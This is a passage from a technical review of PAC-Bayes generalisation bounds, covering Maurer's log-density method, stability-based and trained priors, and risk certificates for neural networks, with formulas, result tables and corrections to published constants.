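To handle F and the log density separately, Maurer applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

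ψ_F(h) ≤ ½ ln E_S exp 2F(h,S) + ½ ln E_S exp 2( H_Q(h,S) − E_{S′} H_Q(h,S′) )

The F part contributes nothing. Replacing one example changes 2H_Q by at most 4c, so the other part is at most nc². With a = c² + ln(1/δ)/n, the best choice of λ(h) gives

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ 2√( v(h)·a ) + a

In the example, a is 0.0103. The limit on the gap is 0.112 at the largest possible variance of 0.25, and 0.051 at a variance of 0.04.

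The variance is unknown, but for losses between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed L(h). Substituting this and solving for the true risk gives

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ 2√( L̂(h,S)·a ) + (3 + 2√2)·a

The published constant of 5 should be 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83; the error comes from expanding a square incorrectly. At zero training error, the corrected limit is 0.060.

For the Gibbs posterior, a = β²/n² + ln(1/δ)/n, and Maurer describes the resulting rate at small training error as close to 1/n. That requires β to grow no faster than √n. At β = 100, which is √n in the example, the bound for a hypothesis with no training errors is 0.0023, compared with 0.018 for the bound without the variance. But a Gibbs posterior at such a high temperature seldom produces hypotheses with no training errors.

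The binary KL does better here too. Taking F = (n/2)·kl(L̂(h,S), L(h)) in the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives

kl( L̂(h,S), L(h) ) ≤ 2c² + [ ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ) ]/n

and this limits the true risk to 0.021 at zero training error.

Differential privacy can also provide this kind of guarantee. One draw from the Gibbs posterior is 2β/n-differentially private, so the limits on max-information in the previous section apply to the drawn hypothesis. Rivasplata and colleagues gave a bound of this type in an appendix, but stated it for a Gibbs prior with any posterior, which the privacy of a single draw does not justify. The bound does hold for a hypothesis drawn from the Gibbs posterior, and it gives 0.109, or 0.16 in the simplified form they printed. The figure of 0.460 therefore makes the progress since 2020 look larger than it was. With the sharper limit on max-information that Lampert and colleagues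 proved in 2026, the privacy approach gives the smallest values in the comparison.

| Method (n = 10,000, β = 1,000, δ = 0.05) | Gap, any training error | Gap, zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| Stability argument of 2020 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Fixed prior, binary KL | 0.225 | 0.096 |
| Log-density method, F = λ × gap | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Log-density method, Bernstein-type F | 0.112 | 0.060 |
| Log-density method, binary KL | 0.103 | 0.021 |
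| Privacy of one draw, 2015 constants | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| Privacy of one draw, 2026 constants | 0.066 | 0.009 |

The log-density method still covers cases that privacy does not. One is an unbounded loss, for which the density ratio between neighbouring samples may have no upper limit. If the loss of each hypothesis is sub-Gaussian with its own parameter s(h), and none exceeds s, Maurer proves that

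L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ s(h) [ 4√2·sβ/n + 2√( ln(1/δ)/n ) ]

For a loss between 0 and 1, both parameters can be set to 1/2, and the limit in the example is 0.159. The constants are larger because the bound depends on the hypothesis drawn.

### Adding noise to a stable algorithm

Many learning algorithms are deterministic and return a single vector of weights A(S). Adding random noise to that vector turns the output into a distribution with a density. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, measure the stability of such an algorithm by its sensitivity coefficient c_A, the largest distance that A(S) can move when one example changes.

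A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a wide margin, minimises an average loss plus (r/2)‖w‖², where r sets the strength of the regularisation. For inputs of length at most 1, replacing one example changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2/n. Since the penalty has curvature r in every direction, the solution moves by at most 2/(rn), which bounds the SVM's coefficient.

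The earlier argument applies directly to noise with density proportional to exp(−‖h − A(S)‖/σ). By the triangle inequality, replacing one example changes H by at most c_A/σ, so Maurer's bound on the gap is c_A/σ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The first term can be halved, because moving the centre leaves the normaliser unchanged and so avoids the doubling. However, this noise is large in high dimensions. With d weights, its typical length is dσ, compared with √d·σ for Gaussian noise.

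Gaussian noise needs a different argument because a small shift of A(S) can change its Hamiltonian, −‖h − A(S)‖²/(2σ²), by an arbitrarily large amount when h is far from A(S). In 2018 Rivasplata and colleagues avoided this problem by using a Gaussian prior centred on the expected output E A(S). This centre can't be computed, but it depends only on the data distribution, so the prior is fixed and the usual bound holds. The divergence between the posterior and this prior is ‖A(S) − E A(S)‖²/(2σ²), which is bounded when the algorithm is stable.

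To see how, reveal the examples one at a time and track the expected output. Each example moves it by at most c_A. These moves are uncorrelated, so their expected squared lengths add up, and the output variance V(A) = E‖A(S) − E A(S)‖² is at most nc_A². Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the distance shows that, with probability at least 1−δ,

‖A(S) − E A(S)‖ ≤ √n·c_A ( 1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)) )

With probability at least 1−2δ, the 2018 bound is therefore

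kl( L̂(Q_S,S), L(Q_S) ) ≤ (1/n) [ (nc_A²/(2σ²)) (1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² + ln((n+1)/δ) ]

Rivasplata and colleagues tested the stability-based bound on SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, using one data set of 768 examples and another of 7,200. They compared it with the same bound for a prior centred at zero. On the smaller set, the stability-based bound was tighter for almost all settings with strong regularisation, but on the larger set it was tighter for only some of them. It became loose as the regularisation weakened, because c_A grows in proportion to 1/r. Two older stability bounds, based on the SVM's training loss, were vacuous for nearly all settings. On the larger set, the new bound also seemed better for choosing the SVM's settings, and the SVM chosen this way had a test error of about 0.12. They describe the new bound as "perhaps" the first nontrivial bound that uses stability.

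Maurer's version for Gaussian noise applies to a single draw and has no ln n. It requires σ² ≥ 12nc_A², and then, with probability at least 1−δ,

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ √( [ 3V(A)/σ² + ln(1/δ) ]/n )

The proof changes the measure to a Gaussian centred on E A(S) and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate F from the density ratio. The ratio contributes an exponential moment of ‖A(S) − E A(S)‖², which the condition on σ keeps small. The factor of 3 comes from computing a Gaussian integral with twice the correct variance. With the correct variance, the factor becomes 1 and the condition relaxes to σ² ≥ 4nc_A².

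Within the range that the theorem covers, a smaller output variance V(A) tightens the bound very little. The condition on σ already makes 3V(A)/σ² at most 1/4, while ln(1/δ) is 3.0 at δ = 0.05. With 10,000 examples, the limit on the gap is 0.0180 for the largest permitted variance and 0.0173 for a variance of zero. Maurer presents the dependence on V(A) as an advantage because V(A) can be far below nc_A² when the data distribution is benign, but the variance of the loss matters more. A Bernstein-type F, as above, lowers the limit to 0.0075 for a hypothesis with v(h) = 0.04.

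At the smallest noise that Maurer's theorem permits, the 2018 bound limits the average gap to 0.026 at the same overall confidence, by Pinsker's inequality. But the 2018 bound has no condition on σ, so it still limits the average gap to 0.12 when σ is only a tenth of √n·c_A and Maurer's theorem does not apply.

Whether a predictor stays accurate under the required noise depends on the algorithm. For a linear SVM with 10,000 examples, inputs of length 1 and r = 0.1, c_A is 0.002 and the published condition requires σ to be at least 0.69. Noise at that level misclassifies about 7% of the examples with a score of exactly 1, the edge of the margin. With the corrected condition, σ can be 0.4, and the noise misclassifies 0.6% of them. For neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, Rivasplata and colleagues left finding the sensitivity coefficients to future research. The SVM argument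 does not apply to these networks, because their training loss is not convex and a small change in the data can lead to a distant solution.

### Stable distributions as priors

A bound on ξ does not depend on the posterior, so each of these distributions can also serve as a sample-dependent prior. The averaged form of the general inequality then holds for all posteriors at once. For a Gibbs prior, privacy of a single draw does not guarantee this.

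With the Gibbs prior G_β, Maurer's limit on ξ gives, for any λ fixed in advance and all Q,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q,S) + λ/(8n) + β/(2n) + [ KL(Q,G_β) + β²/(2n) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ

In the example with β = 1,000, a posterior with a divergence of 100 from this prior has a gap of at most 0.138 if λ is about 3,500. The 2020 bound fixes λ at √n = 100 and so divides the divergence by 100, which makes the bound vacuous for this posterior. Rivasplata and colleagues observe that setting Q equal to the prior minimises the penalty, but not necessarily the bound on the true risk, because another posterior may have a lower training error.

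Evaluating the bound is harder, because the divergence, KL(Q,π) + βL̂(Q,S) + ln Z(S), includes the normaliser Z(S). For nonnegative losses, ln Z(S) is at most zero, so the bound remains valid without it. But the other two terms sum to at least KL(Q,π), so the data-dependent prior then has no advantage over π. Keeping the advantage requires a good upper bound on Z(S).

A Gaussian prior centred on the output of a stable algorithm avoids this difficulty if the posterior is also Gaussian. One could train a strongly regularised model for the centre and then train the posterior freely on the same data. With F = (n/2)·kl and the corrected constant, the bound for all Q is

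kl( L̂(Q,S), L(Q) ) ≤ [ 2KL(Q,π_S) + 2V(A)/σ² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ) ]/n

provided that σ² ≥ 4nc_A². The dependence of the prior on the sample adds at most 0.5 through V(A), but the Cauchy–Schwarz step doubles the divergence and the confidence term. In the earlier example with 60,000 examples, a stable prior that lowered the divergence from 500 to 100 would reduce the limit on the true risk from 0.044 to 0.034, compared with 0.030 for a private prior with ε = 0.01. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, can reduce the factor of 2 on the divergence to 1.1, but it requires a prior about 7.4 times as wide.

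### Why β must stay below n

Maurer's bound for the Gibbs posterior reaches 1, and so becomes vacuous, at β = n. Better constants can only increase the β at which this happens. The 2026 limit on max-information roughly halves the main term, so the resulting bound becomes vacuous near β = 2n.

The obstacle is that c is defined as the largest change over all samples and all hypotheses. It equals β/n whether the labels are true or random, so any bound computed from it is the same in both cases. Maurer and colleagues list six papers with Gibbs bounds of order β/n or √(β/n), and point out that all these bounds hold equally for random labels. Such bounds must therefore become vacuous once β is large enough for a network to fit random labels, even if the true labels are easy to learn.

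Small values of β avoid the problem but fit the data poorly. For MNIST with 10,000 examples, Maurer estimated in 2025 that the fixed-prior bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only at β of about 100, where the training error is very large. According to the 2024 paper, its method probably cannot be extended to β > n "without very strong and unnatural assumptions". Bounds for β > n instead use the training losses of the particular sample at higher temperatures, and some also hold throughout a run of Langevin dynamics.

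## Computing risk certificates for neural networks

A risk certificate for a particular trained predictor contains the KL divergence that training on the actual sample produced, so it can differ between true and random labels, unlike the bounds for stable algorithms. This divergence is easy to compute when the distributions over the weights are Gaussian. The only other difficulty in the binary KL bound is the posterior's average training error, which one has to estimate by drawing networks from the posterior.

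### The procedure

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, computed certificates in five steps:

1. Choose a Gaussian prior over the weights. Its centre is either a vector of random initial weights or the result of training on part of the data, and every weight has the same standard deviation.
2. Start the posterior at the prior and train its centre μ and standard deviations σ by gradient descent. Each step draws standard Gaussian noise V, sets the weights to μ + σV (multiplying weight by weight), and adjusts μ and σ to lower an upper bound on the risk.
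3. Draw m networks from the finished posterior and compute their average error A on the n certification examples.
4. Correct for having drawn only m networks. With probability at least 1−δ′ over the draws, L̂(Q,S) ≤ kl⁻¹(A, ln(2/δ′)/m).
5. Insert this limit into the binary KL bound and invert it:

L(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹(A, ln(2/δ′)/m), [KL(Q,π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n )

The certificate can fail because of the sample, with probability at most δ, or because of the random draws, with probability at most δ′, so it holds with probability at least 1−δ−δ′. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01, which gives a confidence of 96.5%. They use m = 150,000 draws, so step 3 takes nine billion predictions on the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

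One of their MNIST networks had three fully connected layers and a randomly centred prior. Its empirical risk was 0.095, including about 0.002 from the correction in step 4. The divergence was about 8,300, or 0.138 per example, and the certificate was 0.316. The confidence term ln(2√n/δ) was only 9.9, so nearly all of the difference between 0.095 and 0.316 came from the divergence. The network's test error was 0.092.

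The analyst must fix the prior, the loss and the two failure probabilities before looking at the certification examples. Because the bound holds for all Q at once, the learning rate, the number of training steps and even the training objective may depend on the results.

Trying several priors requires a union bound, but this loosens the bound only slightly. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues searched over seven prior widths and several settings for training the prior, and kept the run with the lowest certificate. They note that with 30,000 certification examples, even 42 million combinations would add only 0.0006 to the right side of the binary KL bound. Keeping the best of C posteriors after step 3 also requires dividing δ′ by C, which adds (ln C)/m in step 4.

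Selecting settings this way requires no separate validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, lower certificates were associated with lower test errors.

### Training on a bound

Step 2 cannot use the classification error, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the gradient is usually zero. The usual substitute is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. To keep it between 0 and 1, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues raise probabilities below 0.00001 to that value and divide the loss by ln 100,000, or 11.5. On this scale, the loss for a wrong prediction can be as low as 0.06. A low bound on the rescaled cross-entropy therefore guarantees little about the error rate, so they compute the final certificate from the classification errors.

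John Langford and Rich Caruana computed a PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network with Gaussian noise on its weights in 2001. Dziugaite and Roy applied the idea to modern networks in 2017, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They minimised a bound by stochastic gradient descent and obtained non-vacuous certificates for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their objective was essentially the square-root bound, which is loose at low error rates. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the fully connected MNIST network with both this objective and the quadratic bound. They obtained a certificate of 0.330 with the former and 0.316 with the latter, so the choice of objective mattered only slightly.

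Both objectives are simplifications of the binary KL bound. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, minimise the bound itself. Although the inverse kl⁻¹ has no explicit formula, its gradient does. If q is the empirical risk, κ the complexity term and B = kl⁻¹(q,κ), then

∇B = [ B(1−B)/(B−q) ] · [ ln( B(1−q)/(q(1−B)) ) ∇q + ∇κ ]

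The logarithm determines how much the empirical loss must fall to justify moving the posterior further from the prior. In one of the MNIST runs, the empirical cross-entropy was 0.058, κ was 0.052 and B was 0.165. At these values, an increase of 0.01 in κ is worthwhile if it lowers the empirical loss by more than 0.0086. The quadratic bound would require a reduction of 0.014, so training with it keeps the posterior too close to the prior.

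A further mismatch is that training minimises cross-entropy while the certificate concerns errors. García-Pérez and colleagues observed that cross-entropy and errors were nearly proportional during training, so they multiplied the cross-entropy gradient by the running ratio of errors to cross-entropy. This lowered their MNIST certificate from 0.356 to 0.325. When they also tuned the weight of the divergence, three objectives all gave a certificate of 0.315, the same value that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained in 2020 for this architecture with the quadratic bound and a search over settings.

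Tuning this weight to reduce the test error raises the certificate. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues gave the divergence a very small weight while training a convolutional network on MNIST, the test error fell from 0.051 to 0.031, but the certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282.

CIFAR-10 is much harder for priors that use no data. García-Pérez and colleagues certified an error of at most 0.738 for a network with 9,946 weights and 0.758 for one with 315,722, while random guessing has an error of 0.9. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained much lower bounds with priors trained on part of the data, although García-Pérez and colleagues present theirs as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. Without priors trained on data, the bounds for networks of nine or more layers were still vacuous.

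### Priors trained on part of the data

A simpler alternative to a private prior is to train the prior's centre on some of the examples and compute the certificate from the others. The ordinary bound then applies, even if the posterior is trained on all the data.

The disadvantage is that n in the bound is now only the number of certification examples. If half the data is used for the prior, each unit of divergence has twice the weight, so the divergence has to fall by more than half for κ to improve. In practice it falls much further. For the fully connected MNIST network, the divergence per example dropped from 0.138 to 0.001.

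The table shows results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for the objective that gave the lowest certificate in each case. The posterior's test error is the average test error of networks drawn at random from it.

| Data and network | Data used for prior | Test error, prior centre | Test error, posterior | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | none | 0.879 | 0.092 | 0.316 |
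| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | none | 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 50% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 6 million weights | 70% | 0.217 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 13 million weights | 50% | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 13 million weights | 70% | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.167 |

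For the largest network, increasing the prior's share of the data from 50% to 70% reduced the certification set from 25,000 images to 15,000. The certificate still improved because the better prior made fewer errors.

The certificates for trained priors seem slightly too low. They match the published errors and divergences only if n is the size of the full training set, but the bound requires n to be the number of certification examples. With n = 15,000, the last certificate in the table becomes 0.171 or 0.176, depending on which n the published divergence refers to.

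García-Pérez and colleagues avoid trained priors because they consider this method equivalent, on tasks like CIFAR-10, to an ordinary split into training and test data. The table supports this view, since with a trained prior the posterior had almost the same test error as the prior's centre. Nearly all the learning therefore took place before the PAC-Bayesian part began.

Testing the prior network directly would also give a better guarantee. If its error on the 15,000 certification images were 0.149, as on the test set, the standard binomial calculation would give an upper bound of about 0.154 at the same confidence. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network trained on 96% of the training images had an error of 0.0092 on the separate test set of 10,000 images. This gives an upper bound of 0.011 on its error, compared with 0.016 in the table, but uses 10,000 additional labelled images.

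Training the posterior can lower the test error below that of a trained prior, but the certificate is then looser. For the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with half the data used to train the prior, one objective lowered the test error from 0.252 to 0.231 and gave a certificate of 0.373. Another gave a test error of 0.254 and a certificate of 0.290.

### Certificates for a single network

A single-draw bound needs only the training error of the one network drawn, so steps 3 and 4 disappear. Its drawback is that the log density ratio depends on the draw. Suppose the prior and posterior have centres v and w and the same width σ, and the drawn weights are w + ε. Then

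ln (dQ_S/dπ)(h) = ‖w−v‖²/(2σ²) + ε·(w−v)/σ²

The first term is the KL divergence, K. The second is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2K, so for K = 100 the ratio typically lies within about 14 of 100.

This variation matters more in training than in the final certificate. The gradient of the log ratio with respect to w is (w − v + ε)/σ². In a large network, the noise ε is much longer than w − v (about 70 times as long with a million weights and K = 100), so gradient descent on this bound follows mostly noise.

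Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) replace the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, which does not depend on the draw. Their theorem covers every order α > 1. For α = 2, the divergence is

D₂(Q,π) = ln E_{h∼π} [ (dQ/dπ)(h)² ]

and for the two Gaussians it equals ‖w−v‖²/σ², or 2K. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample and the draw,

kl( L̂(h,S), L(h) ) ≤ [ D₂(Q_S,π) + ln(2√n) + 3 ln(2/δ) ]/n

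The proof uses F = (n/2)·kl and applies Markov's inequality twice. With probability at least 1−δ/2, exp F(h,S) for the drawn network is at most 2/δ times its posterior average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of that average by exp D₂(Q_S,π) times the prior average of exp 2F. With probability at least 1−δ/2, this prior average is at most 2/δ times its expectation over samples, which is at most 2√n.

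For a given posterior, the Rényi bound is usually looser than the log-ratio bound, as Viallard and colleagues expected. It contains 2K, whereas the log ratio is around K, and its confidence term is larger. For Gaussians of equal width and δ = 0.05, the log-ratio bound is tighter on all but about 3 draws in 100,000. The Rényi bound can only help if training with it produces a better posterior.

Viallard and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. They trained priors on half the data, saved a candidate after each pass, and chose the one that performed best on the other half, with a union bound over the candidates. They then trained posteriors with their own Rényi bound and with three log-ratio bounds, including that of Rivasplata and colleagues. The Rényi bound gave the tightest average certificate in 20 of 24 settings.

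The difference was greatest for narrow distributions. On CIFAR-10 with σ² = 0.00001 and the higher of two learning rates, the Rényi certificate was 0.302 and the log-ratio certificate was 0.688, while the test errors were all about 0.29. With wider distributions and the lower learning rate, the bounds were almost equal. These results also suggest training with the Rényi bound and then certifying with the log ratio, provided the analyst commits to this choice in advance.

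Viallard and colleagues report that their single-draw certificates were tighter than averaged ones for the same posteriors, with values of 0.013 and 0.036 respectively in one MNIST setting. But they estimated the averaged training error from only 400 networks, and correcting for sampling error raises that estimate from 0.009 to 0.031. With 150,000 networks, the averaged certificate would also be about 0.013. The advantage of the single-draw certificate here is that it requires evaluating one network instead of 150,000.

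### Certifying a network through a surrogate

Even a single-draw certificate applies only to a network with random noise in its weights. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an ordinary trained network f without changing it. They train a second network h, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available, and use the inequality

L(f) ≤ L(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) )

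This holds because f can be wrong only where h is wrong or the two disagree. Estimating the disagreement rate requires examples that f has not trained on, but they need no labels. The binomial distribution gives an upper limit on the true disagreement rate from the number of disagreements observed. For a randomised surrogate, both terms on the right become averages over the posterior.

The targets were a convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.005, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 0.058. ResNet18 is a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. Bazinet and colleagues held out 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure the disagreement. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence.

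For the PAC-Bayesian surrogate on CIFAR-10, they trained another ResNet18 on 60% or 70% of the training data and then added Gaussian noise to its weights. This randomised network had a test error of 0.113 and a certificate of 0.140, lower than the 2020 certificate of 0.167. Its divergence from the prior was only 1.6, so this too was close to an ordinary test on held-out data.

The table compares this with other ways of certifying the surrogate. Model compression bounds a network's risk using the length of its description in bits, and Pick-To-Learn uses the number of training examples needed to reconstruct the network. The last row gives the calculated bound that a direct test of the target would certify if the held-out images had labels and the target's error on them matched its test error.

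| Method | MNIST target (test error 0.005) | CIFAR-10 target (test error 0.058) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 0.018 | 0.174 |
| Model compression | 0.035 | 0.351 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 0.039 | 0.571 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.048 | 0.281 |
| Direct test of the target (calculated) | 0.007 | 0.064 |

The lowest certificates from surrogates come from testing the surrogate on held-out data, with no PAC-Bayesian term. All of them are far lower than the two earlier bounds that Bazinet and colleagues could apply to the unmodified networks. One of these bounds was 0.87 on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, and the other was vacuous.

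Testing the target f directly gives a much better bound on its risk than any surrogate h does. The surrogate bound adds the surrogate's risk L(h) to its disagreement with the target, so an example that the surrogate gets wrong and the target gets right is counted twice. The disagreement is at least L(h) − L(f), so the sum is at least 2L(h) − L(f). For the PAC-Bayesian surrogate on CIFAR-10, this minimum is 0.168 even with unlimited data. The surrogate therefore has to be nearly as accurate as the target for the bound to be tight.

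The method is more useful when labels are scarce. Bazinet and colleagues tested this with two language models, DistilBERT (66 million weights) and GPT2 (124 million), trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. After removing a validation set, they treated 85% of the remaining training data as unlabelled. The surrogates learned partly from the target's predictions on these reviews. Because the same reviews were also used to measure disagreement, the bound required a second union bound over all possible surrogates, so each surrogate needed a short description of about two kilobytes.

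The certificates bound the Huber loss, a smoothed measure of the error in the predicted probabilities, which could not exceed 0.18 in this experiment. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a certificate of 0.059. GPT2 had a test loss of 0.010 but a certificate of 0.152, close to the maximum loss.

The disagreement bound can also compare two networks that are both too large for a useful certificate. Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight of both language models in four bits to save memory. The best four-bit version of each model had a certified disagreement of about 2% with the original, which limits any increase in the error rate to about 2 percentage points.

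## Bounds built from a chosen complexity measure

Most of the certificates so far rely on Gaussian posteriors, because nobody can compute the normalising constant for many other distributions over network weights. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that avoids computing this constant. The user picks any function μ(h,S), such as the training loss or a norm of the weights, and the algorithm draws a hypothesis with probability density proportional to exp(−μ(h,S)). The bound contains the values of μ at two hypotheses in place of the constant. Since μ can be minus the logarithm of any positive density, the method covers almost any posterior.

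### A second draw in place of the constant

Write the posterior density as exp(−μ(h,S))/Z(S), and let π(h) be the density of a prior fixed in advance. The log density ratio in the single-draw inequality is then

ln (dQ_S/dπ)(h) = −μ(h,S) − ln π(h) − ln Z(S)

Only Z(S), the integral of exp(−μ(g,S)) over all hypotheses g, is out of reach. Multiplying and dividing by the prior density turns it into an average under the prior:

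Z(S) = E_{h'∼π} [ exp(−μ(h',S)) / π(h') ]

By Markov's inequality, the quantity in brackets for a single draw h' exceeds 2/δ times its average with probability at most δ/2. Otherwise,

−ln Z(S) ≤ μ(h',S) + ln π(h') + ln(2/δ)

The single-draw inequality, also applied with δ/2, contributes another ln(2/δ). With probability at least 1−δ over the sample, h and h',

F(h,S) ≤ μ(h',S) − μ(h,S) + ln( π(h')/π(h) ) + ln(4ξ/δ²)

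For F = n·kl and a uniform prior on a bounded set of weights, the prior densities cancel and the bound becomes

kl( L̂(h,S), L(h) ) ≤ [ μ(h',S) − μ(h,S) + ln(8√n/δ²) ]/n

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 13.6, compared with 9.2 when the density ratio is known.

### The cost of moving away from the prior

The terms in μ and π add more to the bound. Together they equal the log density ratio at h minus the log density ratio at h', and their average over both draws is KL(Q_S,π) + KL(π,Q_S). The second divergence appears because Z(S) is treated as unknown, and it can be much larger than the first. In the earlier Gaussian example, where each of a million weights is narrowed to a tenth of its prior width, the first divergence is 1.8 million and the second is about 47 million. For a Gaussian posterior, it is therefore much better to use the known constant.

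More draws from the prior can help. Markov's inequality also applies to the average of the bracketed quantity over k draws. This average is at least 1/k times the largest of the k values, so the bound then depends on the best draw, with an added term of at most ln k. But if good hypotheses are extremely rare under the prior, no practical number of draws will include one.

At the other extreme, if μ is constant and the prior is uniform, μ(h',S) − μ(h,S) is zero and only the 13.6 remains, so the bound on the true risk is very close to the training error. However, the posterior is also uniform, so the algorithm has learned nothing, and almost every network it draws has a training error near that of guessing.

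The choice μ = αL̂(h,S), where α has the same role as the inverse temperature β, lies in between. Viallard and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A ten-class network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 0.54 on this scale. Suppose h' is such a network and the trained network h has a loss of 0.02 and a training error of 0.01. At α = n, the difference in μ adds 0.52 per example, and the bound on the true risk is about 0.44. At α = √n, it adds only 0.002, but the posterior is much less concentrated on networks with low loss.

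### How μ differs from F

Which hypothesis the algorithm draws depends on μ and not on the function F. The exponential moment of F must be small, but μ needs no moment condition because it does not appear in ξ. μ may depend on the sample in any way and need not be related to generalisation.

The sign of μ(h,S) in the bound is also the opposite of what "complexity measure" suggests. Classical bounds on the generalisation gap are smaller for less complex hypotheses. Here, for a given h', the bound is larger for hypotheses with lower μ, because the posterior favours them more. If μ is a weight norm, the theorem therefore gives no reason to think that networks with small norms generalise better. Viallard and colleagues call μ the parametric function and use "complexity measure" for the whole right-hand side.

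Viallard and colleagues also show how to recover older bounds from the theorem, such as those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of hypotheses can fit random signs. The derivation uses a μ that contains the unknown gap, and the proof assumes the older bound. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the recovered bound is looser than the original by about 0.066. They acknowledge that deriving a new bound of this type would require further work.

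### Informed priors

A uniform prior makes h' an untrained network, for which μ is usually high. An informed prior has density proportional to exp(−ω(h)), where ω may depend on a separate sample S′ but not on S. Its own normalising constant cancels, and the bound becomes

kl( L̂(h,S), L(h) ) ≤ (1/n) { [μ(h',S) − ω(h')] − [μ(h,S) − ω(h)] + ln(8√n/δ²) }

Only the difference between μ and ω now matters. We can split the 60,000 examples into two halves, S and S′, and let μ and ω be α times the training loss on S and S′ respectively, with α = n = 30,000. If each of the two networks has a loss of 0.02 on its own half and 0.025 on the other, the terms in μ and ω add 0.01 per example instead of 0.52. The bound on the true risk then falls from 0.44 to about 0.03. As with the trained priors of the previous section, this leaves fewer examples for the bound.

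### Experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST

Viallard and colleagues tested the bounds on MNIST and FashionMNIST with a network of about 7,800 weights. It had four convolutional layers, each with ten channels and 5×5 filters. They approximated draws from the posterior and from informed priors with ten epochs of SGLD in batches of 64, and averaged results over five runs.

The first experiment used μ = αL̂, with α between √n and n, where n is the sample size. Larger values of α tended to give lower test errors. The bounds grew with α, except for the one with an informed prior trained on half the data, which stayed tight.

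One of the two comparison bounds adapts the older result by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, whose prior depends on the true risk. Its proof uses the wrong sign for a square root in solving a quadratic inequality, and the main term should be α²/(2n) instead of α²/(8n). At α = n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 0.01, the correction raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.44, about the same as the new bound with a uniform prior, so the published comparison is too favourable to the older method. The other comparison bound uses a prior made private by a high temperature and includes the crude privacy penalty of nε.

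The second experiment mixed the training loss with a measure of the weights:

μ = α [ tL̂(h,S) + (1−t) f(h,S) ]

with α = n and t between 0 and 1. Five choices of f were weight norms: two distances from the initial weights, the sum of squared weights, a product of the layers' norms, and the path norm, which adds up products of squared weights along all routes through the network. The sixth was an ideal measure, the absolute difference between training and test loss.

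With the ideal measure, the test error fell quickly as t rose to 0.3, while the bound stayed tight. With the norms and a uniform prior, test errors and bounds improved only once t reached about 0.7, and the gap between them grew. With an informed prior, the bounds stayed tight as the test errors fell. The sum of squares did badly throughout because SGLD failed to minimise the objective. Viallard and colleagues conclude that adding a norm does not help tighten the bounds.

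In the third experiment, they first trained a network h_SGD by ordinary stochastic gradient descent for one to ten epochs. They then set

μ(h,S) = n |f(h,S) − f(h_SGD,S)|

and used only uniform priors. For f, they tried the same norms, the ideal measure, and a neural network trained to predict the gap. They also tried μ = n·f(h,S) directly. All the norms gave vacuous bounds, with a mean value of 1. The factor n explains why: the bound becomes useless once the norms of a trained and an untrained network differ by more than a few units. The learned measure gave tight bounds, close to those for the ideal measure. Viallard and colleagues call this a step towards tight bounds without data-dependent priors.

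The predictor was trained on networks from 5,000 training runs that held out between 10% and 99% of the training data. It took a network's weights as input, scaled to unit length, and had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its results changed drastically with batch size, learning rate and validation split.

### Whether the tight bounds are valid

If valid, these results would be a large advance. Without a data-dependent prior, the best MNIST certificate in the previous section was 0.217, for a test error of 0.051. But the theorem requires h to be an exact draw from the stated distribution, and Maurer and colleagues consider direct sampling impossible even for the ordinary Gibbs posterior. The problem here is more serious than ordinary sampling error because SGLD started from h_SGD. The SGLD step size also halved after every epoch, so a longer run would have moved the weights very little.

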